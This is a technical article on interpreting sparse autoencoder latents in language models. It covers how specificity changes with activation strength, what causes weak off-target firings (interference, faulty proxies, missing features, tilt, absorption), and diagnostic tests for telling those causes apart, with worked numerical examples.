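Measuring SAE latents across their whole range goes back to *Towards Monosemanticity*, and the Arabic-script latent is its clearest case. As a proxy for Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues used a likelihood ratio, which is a string's probability in Arabic-script text divided by its probability in the data as a whole. By Bayes' rule, this equals the probability that the string is Arabic divided by the share of Arabic in the data. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so the proxy works almost like a yes-or-no test, with a ratio of about 770 for a string made entirely of Arabic characters and near zero for a string with any other characters in it.

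By this proxy, 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires are in Arabic script. The share is 25% when the latent is barely active and rises with activation strength, reaching 98% above a strength of 5. Some of the apparent errors occur because the proxy does not count spaces and punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts as Arabic.

A specificity of 25% is poor for a detector, since three out of four detections are false positives. But it is about 190 times the base rate of 0.13%, so even the faintest firings are far from random with respect to Arabic. A plot of specificity should include the base rate as a horizontal line. If a latent's curve falls to that line at the weak end, its faintest firings are no more likely to be on topic than a randomly chosen token.

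Specificity depends on the text used to measure it. Suppose the latent behaves the same way on each kind of token but is run on text with a tenth as much Arabic. The share of Arabic among the faintest firings would drop from 25% to about 3%, and the share among the strongest from 98% to about 83%. In text that is half Arabic, even the faintest firings would be over 99% Arabic. Anyone who plans to use a latent as a detector should measure its specificity on the kind of text where they will use it.

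The Hebrew-script latent has a similar curve. It is highly specific when strongly active, but it fires weakly on other text, especially on other languages with their own scripts. The curve alone cannot show whether this weak firing reflects a shared property of those languages or a fixed overlap with their directions.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a second language model that differed only in its random starting point, and trained an SAE on it. Its Arabic latent closely matches the original (their activations have a correlation of 0.91), but it is more specific at strengths between 0 and 1. So the amount of weak off-target activation for the same property can vary between training runs, although this comparison does not separate the effect of the new model from that of the new SAE.

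### Rating latents that have no proxy

Most latents respond to things that no simple program can detect. For these, Bricken and colleagues used a human rater, one of the authors, who did not know whether each unit was a latent or a neuron. They divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and had him rate a sample of 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. He formed one interpretation of each unit from all its intervals, then scored each sampled interval against it.

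Scores ran from 0 to 14, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median latent interval scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. Stronger intervals matched the interpretations better than weaker ones. Many latents were consistent over their whole range, while some were consistent over the top 60% and quickly became harder to interpret below that.

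The result for weak intervals is less reassuring than it looks, because only 5 of the 14 possible points are for how well the tokens in the interval fit the interpretation. The other 9 are for the rater's confidence, how specific the interpretation is, and whether the latent raises the probability of suitable next tokens. A weak interval whose tokens do not fit at all could therefore still score 9 if it got full marks on the other criteria. A score of 12 is better evidence because it requires at least 3 of the 5 points for fit.

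The rater also scored few intervals per unit, about two and a half out of a possible 11 (412 intervals from 162 units). The decline at low strengths is an average over many units and does not give the curve of any particular latent.

Good scores at every strength show that a description predicts a latent's firings, but the latent may only be copying something trivial from the input. In a control experiment, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of the language model, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained another SAE on the result. Many of the new latents fired on a single token, such as "file", even in their weakest intervals. These latents were so easy to describe that the SAE on the shuffled model got a higher median score in the automatic test than the SAE on the real one.

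### Counting firings and weighting them

A specificity curve does not show how many firings occur at each strength, so a latent that is mostly on topic can have the same curve as one that is mostly off topic. The intervals can be added up in two ways, which can give very different results. A hypothetical latent might fire 600 times at strength 0.5, where 25% of firings are on topic, and 400 times at strength 6, where 98% are.

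| Strength | Firings | On topic | Total strength | On-topic strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 600 | 150 | 300 | 75 |
| 6 | 400 | 392 | 2,400 | 2,352 |
| Both | 1,000 | 542 (54%) | 2,700 | 2,427 (90%) |

The latent is on topic in 54% of its firings, or 90% if each firing is weighted by its strength. A simple average of the two intervals' specificities, 25% and 98%, gives 61.5%, which matches neither figure. Anyone who samples equally from each interval has to weight each specificity by the total number of firings in that interval before quoting an overall figure.

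Bricken and colleagues drew the weighted version for the Arabic latent, using a type of plot they credit to Cammarata and colleagues. For each strength, the plot shows the number of firings multiplied by that strength, split between Arabic and other tokens. Most of the total comes from Arabic text.

The right figure depends on the purpose. If a monitor raises an alarm whenever the latent is above zero, 54% of its alarms will be correct, however weakly the latent fires on the false ones. The weighted figure is more relevant for measuring what the latent adds to the reconstructed activity, because stronger firings add more.

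A latent can score poorly even when its firings are weighted by strength. If the example latent had 6,000 faint firings instead of 600, with everything else unchanged, it would be on topic 30% of the time by count and only 57% by weight. Each faint firing would still be small, but the off-topic ones would together account for over two fifths of the latent's total output.

### The argument for calling weak activations noise

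The argument for discounting weak activations has three premises: theory predicts that meaningless weak firings will occur, observed weak firings fit their latents' descriptions poorly, and weak firings have little effect on the model's behavior. Each premise needs its own support, and none of them shows that a particular weak firing is meaningless.

Superposition predicts faint off-target firings, but only at the rate that the latent's threshold implies. If a latent fires on unrelated text far more often than that, superposition explains only a small part of those firings.

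The measurements support the premise that weak firings fit a latent's description poorly, at least for the latents examined this way. The Arabic latent's fall from 98% to 25% is the clearest example. But if the description came from the strongest examples, weak firings may fit it badly because they belong to a second, weaker meaning that nobody wrote down. A judge who scores only "fits" or "does not fit" will get the same curve whether the weak firings come from interference or from a second meaning, so the failures are worth keeping and reading.

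Bricken and colleagues can firmly defend the claim that weak activations have small effects only for single-layer models like the one they studied. In these models, the latent's contribution passes almost directly into the logits, the scores that determine the probability of each possible next token. Apart from a rescaling step, the effect on the logits is proportional to the activation strength, so an activation of 0.5 has a twelfth of the effect of an activation of 6. The researchers also removed the latent's contribution on real text. This made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens at the top of the activation range and at about half the maximum, with a larger effect at the top.

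In a deeper model, later layers process the activity before it reaches the output, and their neurons also have thresholds. A small contribution can push a neuron over its threshold if other inputs have already brought it close, while a large one can have no effect if the neuron remains far below. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that for larger models the premise depends on "conjectures and heuristic arguments", including the argument that such models have many pathways through which information passes almost unchanged. They note that the premise must hold for sufficiently small activations because the model's output changes continuously, but an interpreter cannot determine from this whether 0.5 is small enough.

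Together, the premises justify studying strong activations first, but they don't show that weak activations are noise. Showing that would also require a rate that matches the interference estimate and failures that have no pattern.

### Specificity by strength in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues repeated the measurement in the middle layer of a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They could not write proxies for latents as abstract as "brain sciences", so they had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 firings of each of four latents. The scale ran from 0 (the description is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text that activated the latent). They checked some of the ratings by hand.

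The judge rated all the texts at high strengths as highly consistent with the descriptions, and its ratings fell as the activations weakened. Templeton and colleagues show this decline in plots rather than as percentages. They chose the four latents for their simple interpretations, so the four are not typical. In a separate test on randomly chosen latents, they found that the latents were more specific than neurons.

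A graded scale is useful for weak activations because it can distinguish loosely related text from unrelated text. The Golden Gate latent responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. A yes-or-no proxy for the bridge would count these activations as errors, just like an activation on a cake recipe, but on the four-point scale they can score 1 or 2. Another latent responds to transport infrastructure such as trains, ferries and tunnels, and it activates weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use when assembling mechanical parts. The instructions are off topic, but the resemblance between through-holes and tunnels is probably not a coincidence.

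Templeton and colleagues often find that lower activations keep some connection with the description, but they also expect very weak activations not to be especially meaningful. Both can be true if "very weak" covers only the bottom of the range. They don't worry about these very weak activations, again on the grounds that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. This premise is the hardest to defend outside a one-layer model, and Claude 3 Sonnet has many layers after the one they studied.

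### Evaluations of newer autoencoders

Some later evaluations measure related quantities on newer SAEs, and it is easy to mistake their results for specificity by strength. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, asked how well a latent's activation strengths separate different concepts. They ran labelled texts, such as news articles sorted by topic, through Gemma-2-2B and through SAEs trained on it. For each of $k$ concepts they recorded the distribution $P_i$ of a latent's strengths, and they compared these with the average distribution $M$:

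$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} H(P_i)}{\log_2 k}} .$$

$H$ is the entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. $D$ is 0 if the latent responds to every concept in the same way and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. For example, suppose a latent's activations are strong on 80% of positive film reviews and 20% of negative ones, and weak on the rest. The average distribution is half strong and half weak, with an entropy of 1 bit, and each concept's own distribution has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so $D$ is $\sqrt{1 - 0.72}$, or about 0.53.

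The score, averaged over a layer, was higher for the SAEs than for the model's own neurons on all five data sets. On one set of news articles, it was 0.34 for the neurons, 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.69 for one with about 65,000. On a set of film-review sentences, however, the larger SAE scored only 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the smaller one and 0.18 for the neurons. Making an SAE sparser usually raised the score, but on the film-review sentences, lowering L0 from 116 to 55 reduced the score by 18%. In the published version, Fereidouni and colleagues (2026) added the model DeepSeek-R1 and data with labels for individual words, and confirmed that SAEs separate concepts better than neurons do.

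A latent can have a high separability score even when its weak activations are off topic. For example, a latent that fires at 6 on sports articles and at 0.5 on business articles separates the two perfectly. A specificity curve for "sports" would show that its strong activations are on topic and its weak ones are entirely off topic. Both measures show that activation strength helps to tell the concepts apart, but only the curve shows that the label is wrong for weak activations.

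The score can also understate specificity. A latent that detects quotation marks may be perfectly specific and still score near zero, because quotation marks are about equally common in all the categories. The score that Fereidouni and colleagues use can overstate specificity. They give a unit a score of 1 if all its activations come from one concept, so a latent that fires on a single text in the sample scores 1. This favours sparse latents over neurons that are active on most inputs.

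Zhang and Wang compared latents by their dominance, which is a latent's activation strength divided by the total strength of all active latents on the same input, averaged over many inputs. Dominance is very uneven. In dictionaries with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten that fire most often supply a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and more than 30% in some SAEs. Across hundreds of SAEs, the most dominant latents were harder to interpret than the others and more likely to duplicate one another.

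This is compatible with the finding that strong activations are cleaner, because a specificity curve follows one latent from its weakest to its strongest firings, while Zhang and Wang rank whole latents by their average share of the activity. Suppose a dominant latent is on topic in 30% of its weak firings and 80% of its strong ones, and a less dominant latent in 40% and 95%. Both become cleaner as they get stronger, but the dominant one is on topic less often at both strengths. An interpreter therefore cannot assume that a latent with a large share of the activity fires reliably, and has to measure that latent's curve.

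## Finding the cause of a weak activation

A specificity curve shows how many of a latent's weak firings are off topic, but not why. Bricken and colleagues listed three possible causes for the Arabic-script latent's weak firings: the proxy might be wrong about the text, the language model might be unsure, or the SAE might have fewer latents than the model has features. They did not list overlap between feature directions. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) saw the same pattern in SAEs trained on a different part of the model. Their possible causes also included the proxy and too few latents, but they listed superposition instead of the model's uncertainty.

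Neither group measured how much each cause contributes. Two more causes come from SAE training: a latent can tilt towards a feature that often occurs with its own, and it can split a feature with another latent. The cause matters because a better SAE will not fix a bad proxy, nor will a higher cutoff supply a missing latent.

### The proxy is wrong

Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that fires on DNA sequences, written as long strings of the capital letters A, C, G and T. Their proxy for DNA is a likelihood ratio like the one for Arabic, with random strings of those four letters in place of Arabic text. They applied it to at least two tokens at a time, because a single token such as CAT also occurs in other text. All ten of their random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA. At lower strengths, many of the firings did not count as DNA under the proxy, and these could easily be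 mistaken for interference.

When Bricken and colleagues read the examples, they found that the latent did indicate DNA in all but two of the cases where it disagreed with the proxy. One was "TGG AGT", which the proxy doesn't count as DNA because of the space. Another was the string 5'-TCT, where 5' is the biologists' mark for one end of a DNA strand. The latent fires on the punctuation before the sequence, which is not itself DNA but signals that DNA is about to follow. When they set the latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting the strings after such prefixes. A language model is trained to predict the next token, so a latent may well respond to what is coming, and a proxy based only on the current token will count that as an error.

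A proxy can also be too broad. The proxy for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, also matched hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent. This makes the base64 latent look less sensitive than it is, and could hide off-target activations because any firing on a hexadecimal string would count as correct.

If the rejected examples look right to a human reader, the proxy is probably too strict. Loosening it and redrawing the curve can fix this, but repeated loosening will eventually make the proxy accept everything. It is safer to revise the proxy using half of the rejected examples and test it on the other half.

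A label that is too narrow produces the same curve as a proxy that is too strict, so broader labels are also worth testing. Kissane and colleagues studied a latent in a two-layer model that fires when a token that came right before "board" earlier in the text appears again. For example, it fires on "black" if "blackboard" appeared earlier. Their proxy checked for exact repeats, and some of the apparent false positives at medium activation strengths were looser versions of the same pattern.

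They then tested their label against two broader ones. If the latent responded to repetition in general, it should have fired throughout a repeated sequence of random tokens, but it fired only where "board" was due next. If it simply predicted "board", it should have fired on a sentence about fingernails on a chalk(board), but it stayed off until they put "chalkboard" earlier in the sentence. Neither broader label explains the weak firings.

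### The dictionary is too small

The SAE with the "board" latent has about 16,000 latents, while the model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Kissane and colleagues found 586 latents that seemed to play the same role for other tokens, and 450 of them passed a test of their behaviour on real text, compared with 3 of 500 in a control group. If the model has one such feature for every token, those features alone would need about three times as many latents as the whole SAE has. It is unknown whether it does, but many features may well have no latent.

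A feature without its own latent still adds its direction to the activation vector, and the SAE has to reconstruct that direction from other latents. Suppose the missing feature is present at strength 1, and three latents have orthogonal directions that each have a dot product of 0.5 with the feature's direction. If all three fire at 0.5, the squared error from the missing feature drops from 1 to 0.25. Training will keep these activations if the sparsity penalty is small enough. The activations are off target according to the latents' labels, but together they partly represent a feature that is present in the text.

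Interference usually makes the reconstruction worse, and this gives a useful test. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the SAE's error on a token. Setting latent $i$ to zero changes the squared error by

$$2 z_i\,(d_i \cdot e) + z_i^2 .$$

In the example with the missing feature, $e$ is at right angles to all three latents, so removing one of them raises the squared error by $0.5^2 = 0.25$. In the earlier Hebrew example, the token correctly activates the Hebrew latent at 10 but also activates the Arabic latent at 2. The Arabic activation is pure error, so $d_i \cdot e = -2$, and removing it changes the squared error by $-8 + 4 = -4$, which makes the reconstruction perfect. If removing a weak activation improves the reconstruction, the activation is probably interference or some other encoder mistake. If removing it makes the reconstruction worse, the activation represents something in $x$, though not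 necessarily what the latent's label describes.

If the dictionary is missing a feature, several latents with unrelated labels should also fire weakly on the same texts, and those texts should share a topic that none of the labels covers. A wider dictionary may have a latent for that topic, in which case the weak activations should fade.

### The latent is tilted towards a correlated feature

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic activity in which all feature directions were at right angles to each other, so any mixing of features came from the SAE.

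Their smallest experiment used five features in 20 dimensions, each present in 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. One feature, the hub, tended to appear with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. The experiment used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the highest scores across a batch of inputs and so let researchers set L0 directly, even to a fraction. With an L0 of 2, the SAE recovered all five features exactly. With an L0 of 1.8, it did not, even though the researchers started it from the correct solution. Each of the other four latents gained a component of the hub's direction. When the researchers changed the data so that the hub tended to be absent when the other features were present, those latents gained a negative component instead.

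A latent for feature A can fire weakly on feature B, even if the two are at right angles in the model, when they often occur together. Suppose A is present at strength 1, and B is also present at strength 1 on 60% of those tokens. If the SAE has only one latent for both, it minimizes the squared error by adding 0.6 of B's direction to every A. The average squared error on B is then 0.24, compared with 0.6 if it leaves B out. Scaled to unit length, the latent's direction now has a dot product of 0.51 with B's. If the encoder row points the same way, a token that contains B alone gets a score of 0.51 before the bias, and the "A" latent may fire at about a third of the strength it reaches when both are present.

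Only positive tilts cause false activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that acquires a negative component of Harry Potter because the two rarely occur together. An encoder row with the same tilt would lower the latent's score on Harry Potter text, which could keep it from activating on a real mention of French poetry but would not make it activate falsely.

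A larger experiment, with 50 features and an average of 11 active, confirmed the pattern. At an L0 of 11, the SAE was correct. At 5, every latent mixed several features. At 18, some latents were mixed, but many were still correct. The SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE given the true directions and held to the same L0 had 4.88. Because the wrong dictionary reconstructs better at this L0, more training will not help. The researchers also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so training will move away from it.

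Nobody knows the true L0 of a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking for the L0 at which the decoder directions overlap least, as measured by the average absolute dot product over all pairs of the $h$ latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |d_i \cdot d_j| .$$

The reasoning is that two latents that have both picked up some of the same third feature will overlap. In the toy model, the measure was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2b, it pointed to about the same L0 at which classifiers using a few SAE latents did best on labelled text. The researchers conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. If so, tilted latents are common in published dictionaries, and some of the weak activations attributed to superposition have more to do with the choice of L0.

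If a latent is tilted, its off-target texts should be about things that often occur with its property. This pattern isn't conclusive, because the model itself may store related features in overlapping directions. Retraining the autoencoder at a higher L0 helps distinguish the two causes.

### Two latents divide a feature between them

Some features imply others. Every text about dogs is also about animals, so the "dog" feature never appears without the "animal" feature. Suppose both are present at strength 1 and their directions are at right angles. If an SAE has one latent for each, its sparsity penalty applies to a total strength of 2. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same activity exactly at a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, which lowers the penalty. In toy models, SAEs trained with the L1 penalty learn this solution. The "dog" latent's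 decoder direction becomes the sum of both features, and the "animal" latent stops firing on dogs. Researchers call this *feature absorption*.

To avoid firing on dogs, the "animal" latent needs an encoder row that subtracts the dog direction from the animal direction. The subtraction is exact only when "animal" and "dog" are present at equal strength. If "animal" is present at 1 and "dog" at 0.7, the latent fires at 0.3. This weak activation is on target, since dogs are animals, and a cutoff that removed it would discard a correct detection. A gap in the Arabic-script latent may have a similar cause. Bricken and colleagues found that it failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "ال" (the Arabic "the"), and that another latent specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places.

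Absorption relies on an encoder row that differs from the decoder direction. Forcing the two to be equal, which gives a *tied* SAE, prevents absorption in a toy model with four features and four latents. But a tied SAE still mixes features when it has fewer latents than features. In one toy model, a tied SAE has five latents for 20 features at right angles. Two of the features have their own latents, and whenever either is present, so is a third feature that has no latent. Both latents then include some of the third feature and a negative amount of each other, probably because the SAE would otherwise add the third feature twice when the first two are both present.

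A histogram of such a latent's activation strengths has several peaks. Let the missing feature be "animal" and the two with latents be "dog" and "cat", and suppose that the "dog" latent's direction is 0.9 dog, 0.4 animal and −0.17 cat. With every feature at strength 10 when present, and ignoring the bias, the latent has four possible strengths:

| Text | Sum | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 9 + 4 | 13 |
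| Dogs and cats | 9 + 4 − 1.7 | 11.3 |
| Other animals | 4 | 4 |
| Cats | 4 − 1.7 | 2.3 |

Random interference would instead produce a single slope falling away from the threshold. The toy latents did have four peaks, while latents that tracked one clean feature had one. Both kinds of latent came from the same dictionary, whose directions were all at right angles. Its $c_{\text{dec}}$ score would therefore have been perfect, at least for tied SAEs, so a low value does not guarantee clean latents. When 20 features had to fit into 19 dimensions, with overlaps of about 0.05, related features mixed in much the same way but with more noise.

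Histograms from SAEs trained on language models are harder to read. Their peaks are probably not as well separated, partly because a feature's strength can vary a lot from one text to the next. Features that lie around a circle, like the days of the week, can also produce several peaks without any absorption. And a low peak may be entirely on target. In one real SAE, a latent for a day of the week fires at about half its usual strength when a latent that responds to the space at the start of the token also fires. A second peak is therefore only a reason to read the texts in it.

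### The model has weak evidence for the property

The SAE may also be correctly capturing uncertainty in the model. Bricken and colleagues argue that if a latent's strength reflects the model's confidence that the property is present, its weak activations should sometimes be wrong. If a barely active Arabic latent meant perhaps a one in four chance that the text is Arabic, an error rate of 75% at the weakest strengths would not be a defect.

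The model was very weak, had only one layer, and often received a character in two pieces, so it could fail to recognise a script. The DNA latent may also stay off for the first few tokens of a sequence, although it is the only latent active by the end of a long one, perhaps because the evidence builds up. A lone CAT in capitals could be a heading or an acronym, while CATGGACCT is almost certainly DNA.

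The specificity curve doesn't separate this cause from interference, since weak firings would be less reliable than strong ones under either. The off-target texts may help to separate them. If the model is guessing, those texts should contain something that could reasonably be taken for the property, such as a foreign character, a short run of capitals or half of a word. Changing that evidence is a better test. Lengthening the string of capitals should raise the activation, and replacing it with an ordinary word while leaving the rest of the passage alone should remove the activation. If neither change has much effect, the activation comes from somewhere else in the text.

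### Splitting one weak score

Sometimes the texts have nothing obvious in common, or there are too few of them to judge. It then helps to ask which other latents are pushing the score up on a single token. Write the activation vector as the SAE rebuilds it, but leave out latent $i$, whose activation we want to explain, and let $u$ be whatever the other latents fail to account for:

$$x - b_d = \sum_{j \neq i} z_j d_j + u .$$

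Feeding this to the encoder gives

$$s_i = \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(w_i \cdot d_j) + w_i \cdot u + b_i .$$

This has the same form as the interference formula, but it uses the SAE's own strengths and directions instead of the unknown true ones, so anyone with the SAE can calculate every term.

As an invented example, suppose the Arabic-script latent fires at 0.42 on a token in a Hebrew prayer book, and the split comes out like this:

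| Contribution from | Strength $z_j$ | $w_i \cdot d_j$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew-script latent | 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Religious-text latent | 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Numbered-list latent | 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Remainder | | | −0.06 |
| Score | | | 0.42 |

The rest is the bias, here −0.10, and 0.04 from $u$. If the text really contained Arabic and no other latent represented it, $u$ would contain the Arabic direction and contribute far more than 0.04. As it is, $u$ alone could not push the latent over its threshold, and leaks from other latents account for the whole activation. If the leaks were small and $u$ contributed 0.47, $u$ would account for most of the activation, and the next step would be to look for real Arabic in the text or for a feature that the dictionary lacks.

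Removing the Hebrew contribution lowers the score to 0.17, so the latent would still fire. Also removing the religious-text contribution lowers it to 0.02, and the latent turns off only when all three contributions are removed. A leak from Hebrew is therefore only about half of the explanation. Several contributions adding up like this is typical of random overlap, whereas a leak from one strong feature would produce a single dominant row.

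These subtractions are only arithmetic, though. The encoder adds its terms before the ReLU, so removing one always lowers the score by exactly that term's value, whatever the true cause. Changing the text can provide new evidence, for example by replacing the Hebrew word with a Korean one and running the whole model again. If the Hebrew latent is responsible, the Arabic score should fall by about 0.25, unless the Korean word also adds to it. Another test is to plot the Arabic score against the Hebrew latent's strength across many Hebrew tokens. The slope should be near 0.05.

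A related method splits a latent's score without using the dictionary. Kissane and colleagues trained their SAEs on the outputs of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each SAE takes the concatenated outputs of all the heads in a layer, so each latent's score before the ReLU is exactly the sum of one term per head, plus the bias. For the "board" latent, a single head accounted for 94% of the variance.

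With the attention pattern held fixed, the score can also be split by the earlier token that the information came from. Earlier "board" tokens explained most of the variance over all the latent's firings, and over 99.9% among firings above a strength of 5. Similarly, for a latent for questions that begin with "Which", that word explained more than half of the variance overall and more than 95% among firings above a strength of 2. So the weak firings of these latents draw on other parts of the text far more than the strong ones do. A proxy error can't be the only cause, because a latent doing the same job on badly labelled text should still draw on the same words. Interference, missing features and tilt all remain possible causes.

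The split by latents can't establish the cause either, because it relies on the SAE's dictionary, which may itself be wrong. If training has mixed some of the Arabic direction into the Hebrew latent, the split will show a leak from Hebrew even though the two features are orthogonal in the model. The strengths may also be wrong, because the L1 penalty pushes them down and leaves a little of every active feature in $u$. If Hebrew is present at 5.8 but its latent activates at 5, that alone would produce the 0.04 in the example. And where directions overlap, different sets of features can sum to the same activation vector. In the pentagon, for example, two active features can add up to the same vector as a third. The split can therefore suggest possible causes, but confirming one requires a comparison with another SAE.

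### Comparing dictionaries, settings and models

A wider dictionary is the obvious test for a missing feature. If it has a latent for the off-target topic, and the old latent's counterpart no longer fires there, we can be fairly confident that the feature was missing. But the weak activation may have disappeared only because a latent for a combination of features has taken it over. In a toy model with four independent features and eight latents, an ordinary SAE used some of the extra latents for a duplicate and for a combination of two features. The combination latent formed, again, because activating one latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating two. The separate latents then did not fire when both features were present.

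Training a new SAE at a different L0 tests for tilt. A higher L0 usually means lower thresholds, which let more interference through, so the number of weak firings can rise even as the latents get cleaner. It's better to compare the latents' directions. One way is to run the correlated texts through both SAEs and compare the latents' scores before the bias, relative to their scores on the property itself. The new SAE should also be trained from scratch. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began training at an L0 of 2 and gradually raised it to the correct value of 11, many latents were still wrong at the end. Starting at 20 and lowering it did not cause this problem, so it is safer to start too high if the right value is uncertain.

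Changing the random seed can mean retraining either the SAE or the language model. Training a new SAE on the same model keeps the model's feature directions and changes only the encoder and dictionary, so a weak activation that disappears was a quirk of the old SAE. Training a new language model changes the feature directions too, and accidental overlaps between them should mostly not recur. Proxy errors, real evidence in the text, and correlations between features should appear in both models because they come from the data. Some tilts should also appear in both, since they result from those correlations.

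To compare their two language models, Bricken and colleagues matched each latent with the latent in the other model's SAE whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over about 41 million tokens. The correlations were 0.91 for Arabic, 0.92 for DNA, 0.92 for Hebrew and 0.85 for base64. The Arabic latent's match was more specific to Arabic at low activation strengths, so at least some of the first latent's weak firing on other text isn't needed to detect Arabic script.

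However, a high correlation between two latents is almost no evidence that their weak activations match. Suppose that, in a million tokens, one latent fires at 6 on a thousand of them and at 0.5 on another thousand, while its match fires identically on the first group and never on the second. Their correlation is still above 0.99. A more informative test is to count how often the match fires on the tokens where the first latent fires weakly off target. If the match fires there no more often than on other unrelated text, the cause is specific to one model or SAE.

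Even if the match fires on the same tokens, interference is still possible. Bricken and colleagues point out that languages are good candidates for sharing dimensions because a text is rarely in two languages at once, so two models trained on the same data could both make Arabic overlap with other languages.

A latent's weak activations can have more than one cause, so it makes sense to run the quick tests first, starting with reading the rejected examples.

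| Cause | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Scores just above the threshold; small leaks from several latents, or one strong feature | Removing the activation improves the reconstruction; the off-target tokens change in a new model |
| Wrong proxy or label | Rejected examples look right to a reader | Revise the proxy and test it on fresh examples |
| Missing feature | Unrelated latents fire weakly on one shared topic | A wider dictionary has a latent for the topic |
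| Tilt | Off-target texts often accompany the property | Retrain from scratch at a higher L0 |
| Absorption or shared features | Gaps where a more specific latent fires; several peaks in the histogram | Read the texts in each peak; check which latents fire in the gaps |
| Weak evidence in the model | Off-target texts resemble the property | Add or remove evidence and rerun the model |

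## Testing whether weak activations carry information

Calling a latent's weak activations noise makes two claims. The first is that they are unrelated to the feature, so a weak activation is no evidence that the feature is present or nearby. The second is that the model does not use them, so removing them would not change its output. Either claim can be true when the other is false. A latent for Arabic might activate weakly near Arabic text even though no later layer responds to those activations, and weak activations caused by accidental overlap might still affect the output.

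For the Arabic-script latent, the first claim is false if it covers every weak firing, because a quarter of the faintest ones are on Arabic text, compared with 0.13% of all tokens. It could still be true of the other three quarters. To test this, an interpreter can exclude all Arabic tokens, then compare the tokens where the latent fires faintly with those where it is off. If the first group's documents contain Arabic more often, the faint firings carry information about Arabic, even though none of these tokens is Arabic. Both groups should come from similar documents, such as texts in other non-Latin scripts, because otherwise a latent that responds to foreign languages in general would also pass the test.

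### Interference that improves a reading

The random-overlap estimate treats interference as a sum of unrelated contributions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* examines what happens when features occur together as words do in real text. Its experimental setting, bag-of-words superposition (BOWS), ignores word order. The researchers removed common function words from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the 10,000 most frequent remaining words. For each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, they made a list of 10,000 zeros and ones marking which of these words appear. An autoencoder like the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues then compresses each list into far fewer numbers and reconstructs it. Because the features are words, the researchers know which are present and which direction stores each one.

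With $v_i$ for the direction that stores word $i$, which need not have length one here, the rebuilt value is

$$\hat f_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\lVert v_i \rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot v_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big).$$

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Without the ReLU, the best such autoencoder has a known form: it keeps the $m$ patterns along which the data vary most and discards everything else. Let $P$ be the matrix of all the dot products $v_i \cdot v_j$, measure each $f_i$ from its average, and write $\varepsilon_i = f_i - \hat f_i$ for the error. Subtracting the signal $P_{ii} f_i$ from the rebuilt value leaves

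$$\text{interference}_i = (1 - P_{ii})\, f_i - \varepsilon_i .$$

If the data have low rank, meaning they vary along at most $m$ patterns, the error is zero. The interference is then $(1 - P_{ii}) f_i$, a fixed multiple of the value the autoencoder is meant to recover.

Suppose the names Holmes and Watson always appear in the same texts, and the autoencoder has one dimension for both. It gives each a direction of length 0.71, pointing the same way, so the dot product of either direction with itself or with the other is 0.5. When both names are present, the reading for Holmes is 0.5 from Holmes plus 0.5 of interference from Watson, so removing the interference would lower the reading from the correct value of 1 to 0.5.

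A text about the biologist James Watson mentions Watson without Holmes. Watson then reads 0.5 instead of 1, and Holmes reads 0.5 instead of 0. The autoencoder can remove the false Holmes reading by lengthening both directions to 1 and adding a bias of −1 before the ReLU. Holmes and Watson still read $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ each when they appear together. But if Watson appears alone, both readings are zero, so the autoencoder misses him.

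The two solutions also differ in the size of their weights. The squared lengths of the directions add up to 1 in the first and 2 in the second. In general, filtering out interference requires a length of about one for every feature, so the total is roughly the number of features. When the autoencoder relies on shared patterns, the total is only the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the total is about 10,000 with filtering and 1,000 with shared patterns. Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, therefore favours shared patterns. A tight bottleneck, with far fewer dimensions than features, also favours them because it leaves less room to keep directions nearly at right angles.

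The experiments showed both effects. With 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a circle, the ReLU autoencoder arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six or more, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the negative interference. In the word data, related words formed clear clusters at 200 dimensions. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them.

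### December and Christmas

The twelve months are the clearest example in real text. January appears in the same texts as December and February more often than it does with August, and an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions arranges the months in a circle in calendar order. No two months have directions at right angles, but a linear readout still explains 98% of their variance.

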